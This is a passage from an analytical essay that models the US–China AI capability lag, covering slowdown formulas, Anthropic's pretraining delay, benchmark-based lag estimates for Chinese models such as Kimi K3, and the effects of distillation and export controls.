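| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 22 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 26 | 14 |
| 2.3 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 27 | 12 |
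| 3 | 27 | 16 | 1.7 | 16 | 7 |
| 4.1 | 42 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who measured only the current lag would find 18 months at the start and 26 two years later, and might project 34 months for year four. The actual lag in year four would be one month. The current lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute, and for more than two years that point falls before the leader slowed. The compute ratio and the catch-up time both fall from the first day, so they give much earlier warning. Techno 之王 predicts that a slower frontier would shorten the distance followers have to cover. In this example, the catch-up time shortens immediately, but the current lag takes more than two years to start falling.

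If both sides also improve their algorithms 3.5x a year, the lag begins to shrink sooner. Measured in effective compute, it starts at about nine months, peaks at just under twelve after about a year, and then falls by nearly four months a year. The two sides still draw level after 4.1 years, because equal gains from algorithms don't change the difference between their growth rates.

Suppose the leader solves its power problem and returns to 4x growth after two years. The lag keeps rising for another three months, falls from 27 months to 14 over the next eleven months, and then starts to rise again. The whole fall happens after the leader has recovered, so an analyst could easily blame it on something the leader did in the third year.

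Over those two slow years, the leader makes only as much progress as it would have made in seven months at 4x. It therefore reaches every later level 17 months late. In general, for a slowdown that lasts T years,

**lead lost = T × (1 − growth rate during the slowdown / normal growth rate)**

where both growth rates are logarithmic. The loss is relative to the lead that the leader would otherwise have had.

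### Slowing on purpose

The same formula applies when a leader chooses to slow down. If its compute stops growing completely, it loses exactly as much time as the stop lasts. It loses less time in a partial slowdown of the same length, and in either case the loss stops increasing once growth returns to normal. With a lasting cut in growth, the loss keeps increasing. A leader that cuts growth from 4x to 3x a year loses only two and a half months per year, but its total loss exceeds that of a six-week stop after about seven months and reaches a year after five years.

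Anthropic recently chose a one-time delay of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI developers should slow down but not stop. According to a passage from the essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

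A six-week delay sets Anthropic back by at most six weeks, and probably much less. Its stock of chips can keep growing during the delay, so its compute ratio with any rival need not change. If training compute continues to grow 5x a year, a run that starts six weeks later can also be about 20 percent larger, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

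Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The two assessments are compatible because a six-week delay can determine whether Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model first while hardly changing when such models arrive. If OpenAI doesn't wait, the delay need not reduce the American lead over China.

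Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly better model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, show that a wait before using each new model is closer to a lasting cut in growth than to a one-time delay.

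| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
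| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays stay fairly short because researchers can keep using the best model whose waiting period has ended, which is only slightly worse than those still waiting. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

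None of these measures would gain as much time as Amodei has hoped for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a lasting slowdown in capability gains and suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. But Amodei thinks American models usually lead by 6 to 12 months, so the United States could lose its whole lead if it alone slowed by a year or two.

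In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the US can slow down and keep its lead, but only if Washington gets serious about ensuring that China restrains itself too. If the US starts with 8 times China's compute and its compute growth slows to 1.5x a year while China's stays at 2.5x, the lead ends in about four years. If China also slows to 1.5x, the ratio stays at 8 and China's lag eventually rises to 62 months.

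The United States could also slow somewhat without any agreement. If its growth fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, the same as China's in the example, the ratio would stay at 8 and China would never catch up. The slower Chinese compute grows, the more the United States can slow without reducing the ratio, which is one reason people who favor slowing down often also favor chip controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

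Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination. A leader can stop completely without falling behind only for as long as the follower takes to catch up. In the example, that is 27 months for compute alone, but less than 12 months if the leader's algorithms also stop improving while the follower's keep improving 3.5x a year.

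## The measured lag of Chinese models, 2023 to 2026

The leading American developers have about ten times the compute of their Chinese rivals, which is worth a lead of about 18 months if compute grows 4.5x a year. The lag measured in tests of finished models is much shorter. Most estimates since 2023 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. On several measures the lag shrank in mid-2026, although nothing suggests that the compute ratio had fallen.

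### Testing the models

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. On this scale, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

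Its scores for 2025 show how quickly the lag can change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached about the same level, 145.3, four months later. But the next three Chinese flagships, ending with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, scored no higher. The lag grew by a month every month, consistent with the general rule for a follower that stops improving, and reached eight months. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

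The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. Like Epoch AI's method, CAISI's assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

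The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train on public test questions or similar tasks, sometimes unintentionally, so private tests are probably the better guide.

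*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many researchers use this comparison as a stand-in for the national one because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. For each benchmark, the post measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. It puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones, and restricting the open models to Chinese ones hardly changes the recent results. Some of the lag on private benchmarks may come from faulty setups at the outside companies that run open models for testers, which can lower a model's scores.

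Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models gives shorter lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the hacking ability of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated attack against a corporate network it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, UK AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

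Those results depend on how fast American models were improving before February 2026. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Under the general rule, such a jump affects the lag only once the follower reaches the levels it covered. The cyber lag could therefore start growing again even if Chinese models keep improving at the same pace.

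News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) show that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. The percentage can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum score.

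### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

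Comparing release dates gives a gap of weeks. K3 came out 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But K3 equals those models only on some tests. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that 24 of the 35 cover vision or agents and none covers cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics.

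In the same analysis, K3's lag behind American models depends heavily on the choice of index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. The lower end is measured from the first American model to score above K3, and the upper end from the last one to score below it. Comparing lines fitted to each country's best models gives a lag of 6.1 months.

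scaling01 also estimates the time to catch up. The Chinese trend line reaches the estimated score of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release in April 2026. Counted from mid-July, when K3 came out, the catch-up time was a little under eight months. It is longer than the lag because the American line is steeper.

The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3 only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2.

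| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that gave full control to run code, out of 41 | | 0 | 20 |

The assessment doesn't convert these results into months, and K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark. Still, the assessment is strong evidence against the claim that K3 had caught up in general. Chris McGuire cited it against that claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

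K3 probably did shorten the lag, though. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimated that the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier range of six to nine that was itself debated. A Mozilla report in September put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

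| Period | What the estimate compares | Lag (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 | UK AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 | CAISI |
| First half of 2026 | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |
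| First half of 2026 | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 | Tom's Hardware |

Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 4 to 10 months, so a difference of two or three months between rows with different methods is weak evidence that the lag changed. UK AISI's two figures are the best evidence that it narrowed, because the institute used similar tests both times. But they cover only hacking and predate K3.

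### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these estimates use published models, which developers finish some time before release. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class.

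To convert a lag between releases into a lag between finished models, we need both sides' waiting times:

**lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait**

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released five months earlier. If the American developer held its model for three months before release and the Chinese developer held its own for one, the real lag is seven months. If both held their models for the same time, the real lag is the five months between releases.

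scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States might add about a month, and suspects that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty. That would explain part of K3's apparent catch-up. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long waits are nothing new. If American waits really fell from seven months to four between GPT-4 and Mythos, the lag between finished models shrank by more than the published figures suggest. Two models are too few to establish that, and nobody outside the companies knows the waits for most of the others.

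### Why the lag is shorter than compute predicts

Better algorithms account for much of the difference between 18 months and the measured lag. Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, was trained with about 1.5×10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's rough estimate, less than GPT-4 had used two and a half years before. Yet it scored 145 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Alibaba was at least 30 months behind OpenAI in training compute but five or six months behind the frontier in capability.

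The formula for effective compute gives a rough estimate of how much each explanation could contribute. The table assumes a compute ratio of 10, compute growth of 4.5x a year and algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year. Its last two rows also assume that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) makes the follower's compute three times as effective.

| What the calculation includes | Predicted lag (months) |
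|---|---|
| Compute only | 18 |
| Both sides get better algorithms at the same time | 10 |
| The follower gets them six months late | 13 |
| The follower gets them six months late but gains threefold from distillation | 8 |
| The follower gets them at once and gains threefold from distillation | 5 |

Methods spread quickly. AI Futures Project notes that companies learn from one another's papers and products and hire one another's researchers. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 beat its scores on several tests 4.3 months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for OpenAI's full o1 model.

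Copying has limits. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more compute on experiments than on final runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything. American companies also learn from Chinese ones, and open Chinese models make this especially easy. Epoch AI therefore doubts that imitation alone could make up for a tenfold compute ratio.

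Distillation mainly helps the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" but doesn't close it.

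The evidence for that guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open American model, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. The benefit of distillation also varies by subject and is smaller for smaller models. R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. A model also can't learn everything from another's answers, since reasoning usually requires a lot of trial and error, which takes additional compute.

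The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for K3's weak hacking results. This would make sense if American safeguards keep outsiders from collecting good examples of hacking. The two institutes turned off those safeguards for their tests, so they measured abilities that a Chinese developer couldn't easily have copied.

The lag also depends on how each country divides its compute among developers. The pooling of Chinese chips that AI Futures Project expects can't explain the lags measured so far, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another. Chinese compute also doesn't appear to be more concentrated than American compute. Pilz and Khan put the ratio of US to Chinese compute at 10 to 1 for each country's top five developers, which is no lower than their national ratio of 8 to 1 by user.

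Developers do seem to differ in how much of their compute goes into their best model. American companies use a lot of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, training GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25 FLOP, only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. With a ratio of four instead of ten, the lag predicted in the table falls from ten months to six, even if there is no distillation.

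A threefold gain from distillation, a smaller ratio between the best models' training runs, or faster algorithmic progress could each explain the measured lag, and METR's latest results suggest that algorithmic progress is faster. Together, the three effects would predict a lag of about zero to four months, which is shorter than in most tests. At least one of them must therefore be weaker than assumed here, but we can't determine which from the lag alone.

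### Did the lag follow the compute ratio?

There is no consistent series for the compute ratio. Estimates were about 5 in 2024 and 2025 and between 6 and 11 in 2026, but they come from different researchers counting different things. Epoch AI believes the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, and that this is why the capability gap hadn't either. The gap in training compute had grown somewhat.

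If the ratio did double from 5 to 10 because Chinese growth slowed, the lag in effective compute would lengthen by three months at the growth rates used above. That is less than the difference between the lags measured on public and private benchmarks in the same year, so the existing estimates could easily miss it.

On private benchmarks, the lag lengthened after R1 came out in January 2025, as it would if the compute ratio were growing. In mid-2026, K3 shortened the lag on most measures, and there is no sign of a fall in the ratio large enough to explain this. A simpler explanation is that one developer decided to train a much larger model. Distillation and American delays may also have helped.

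Faster progress can also shorten a time lead while the capability gap stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A seven-point gap equals a lead of 14 months at the slower pace and six months at the faster one. The LessWrong analysis found that Chinese models were notably further behind before mid-2024. If Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months dates from then, faster progress alone could explain the whole fall to about six months, with Chinese models seven points behind throughout.

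Faster progress may also be why open models now catch up sooner. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 for o1-preview and 4.8 for Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era. By the basic rule, catch-up time halves when the follower's growth rate doubles, even if the leader's doubles too and the ratio stays the same. The pattern has only three points, each from a different set of benchmarks, and the model that caught up in the earliest era was an American one, Meta's Llama.

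### The delays of November 2026

The reports changed in late November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Ahmed named export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese developers. A day later EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not come out until 2027, and that the interval between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. It linked both delays to US limits on computing.

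However, Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on October 23, matched an American model after 93 days on a new index of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It was still 11 or 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. The nine-month figure is therefore better read as a warning about the lag in 2027 than as a measurement of the lag in 2026.

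A longer interval between releases lengthens the lag even if each new model is as competitive on its release day as the last one, because the follower's best published model stands still in between. If a model starts five months behind, the figures are:

| Interval between releases | Lag on release day (months) | Average lag (months) | Lag just before the next release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
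| 6 months | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 months | 5 | 11 | 17 |

Doubling the interval adds three months to one developer's average lag. The national lag would grow by less if other Chinese developers released strong models in between, but a delay at Z.ai makes that less likely. The table also shows why lag estimates made on the day of a big release tend to be lower than averages over time.

GLM-5.5 was due in November, the same month the new rule on rented chips took effect. Most of its training should have been finished by then, so the rule probably did not cause any trouble with training. It could still have delayed the launch, because Z.ai needs chips to run the model for customers. Earlier controls and cautious suppliers may also have contributed.

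To attribute the delays to the controls, we would first want evidence that Z.ai and Moonshot lost compute, or failed to get compute they had ordered, before their schedules slipped. If the controls are the cause, the delays should also be worse at developers that rent most of their chips abroad than at those with large stocks in China, and the affected companies should be doing smaller training runs or fewer experiments. The lag on private benchmarks should also grow during 2027, as models trained after the rule's February deadline for existing data centers come out.

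Several other causes could produce the same delays. Z.ai may have had a training run go wrong. Moving work to Huawei's chips takes time, as DeepSeek learned when it tried to train R2 on them. Serving a popular model also takes more chips, which leaves fewer for training the next one.

The crackdown on distillation may be the hardest to separate from chip controls, because both tightened at about the same time. It could also add more to the lag. If distillation triples a follower's effective compute, losing it would eventually add almost five months, while doubling the compute ratio, as happens by 2027 in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, would add three months. Developers cut off from American models should fall behind most on the skills they had been copying, whereas a shortage of chips should hurt most where training or experiments need a lot of compute.

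### Forecasts

AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. It argued that the two countries' shares of world compute would stay about the same, that algorithms leak too easily for either side to keep a large advantage, and that more researchers can't make up for a lack of chips. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold because experiments still need compute, so an advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference.

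The forecast fits K3 and the public benchmarks fairly well, but the lag was above the forecast range in CAISI's estimate and on the private benchmarks. The forecast also assumed China would start concentrating its compute in 2026. Chinese developers reached the range without that concentration, which suggests the forecast underestimated something else, such as distillation. If China now pooled its chips as well, the lag could fall below three months.

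The AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if controls are poorly enforced, but it thinks the United States could keep a large lead until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen, since American companies are building far larger data centers and Chinese ones can't buy enough chips. Companies with more compute can also run more AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may already be widening. scaling01 finds that Anthropic has been gaining 18 points a year on the ECI, even excluding Mythos, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, so Chinese models would never catch up if those trends continued.

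Using the Artificial Analysis index, the same analysis forecasts the opposite, with Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group passing American ones late that year. The ECI is probably the better guide to general capability, because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and depends less on hand-chosen weights. The Artificial Analysis forecast may still be right about everyday coding and office work, where Chinese models have come closest. But Cloutier and colleagues, whose own set of benchmarks ranks K3 above Fable 5, still prefer Fable for their daily work.
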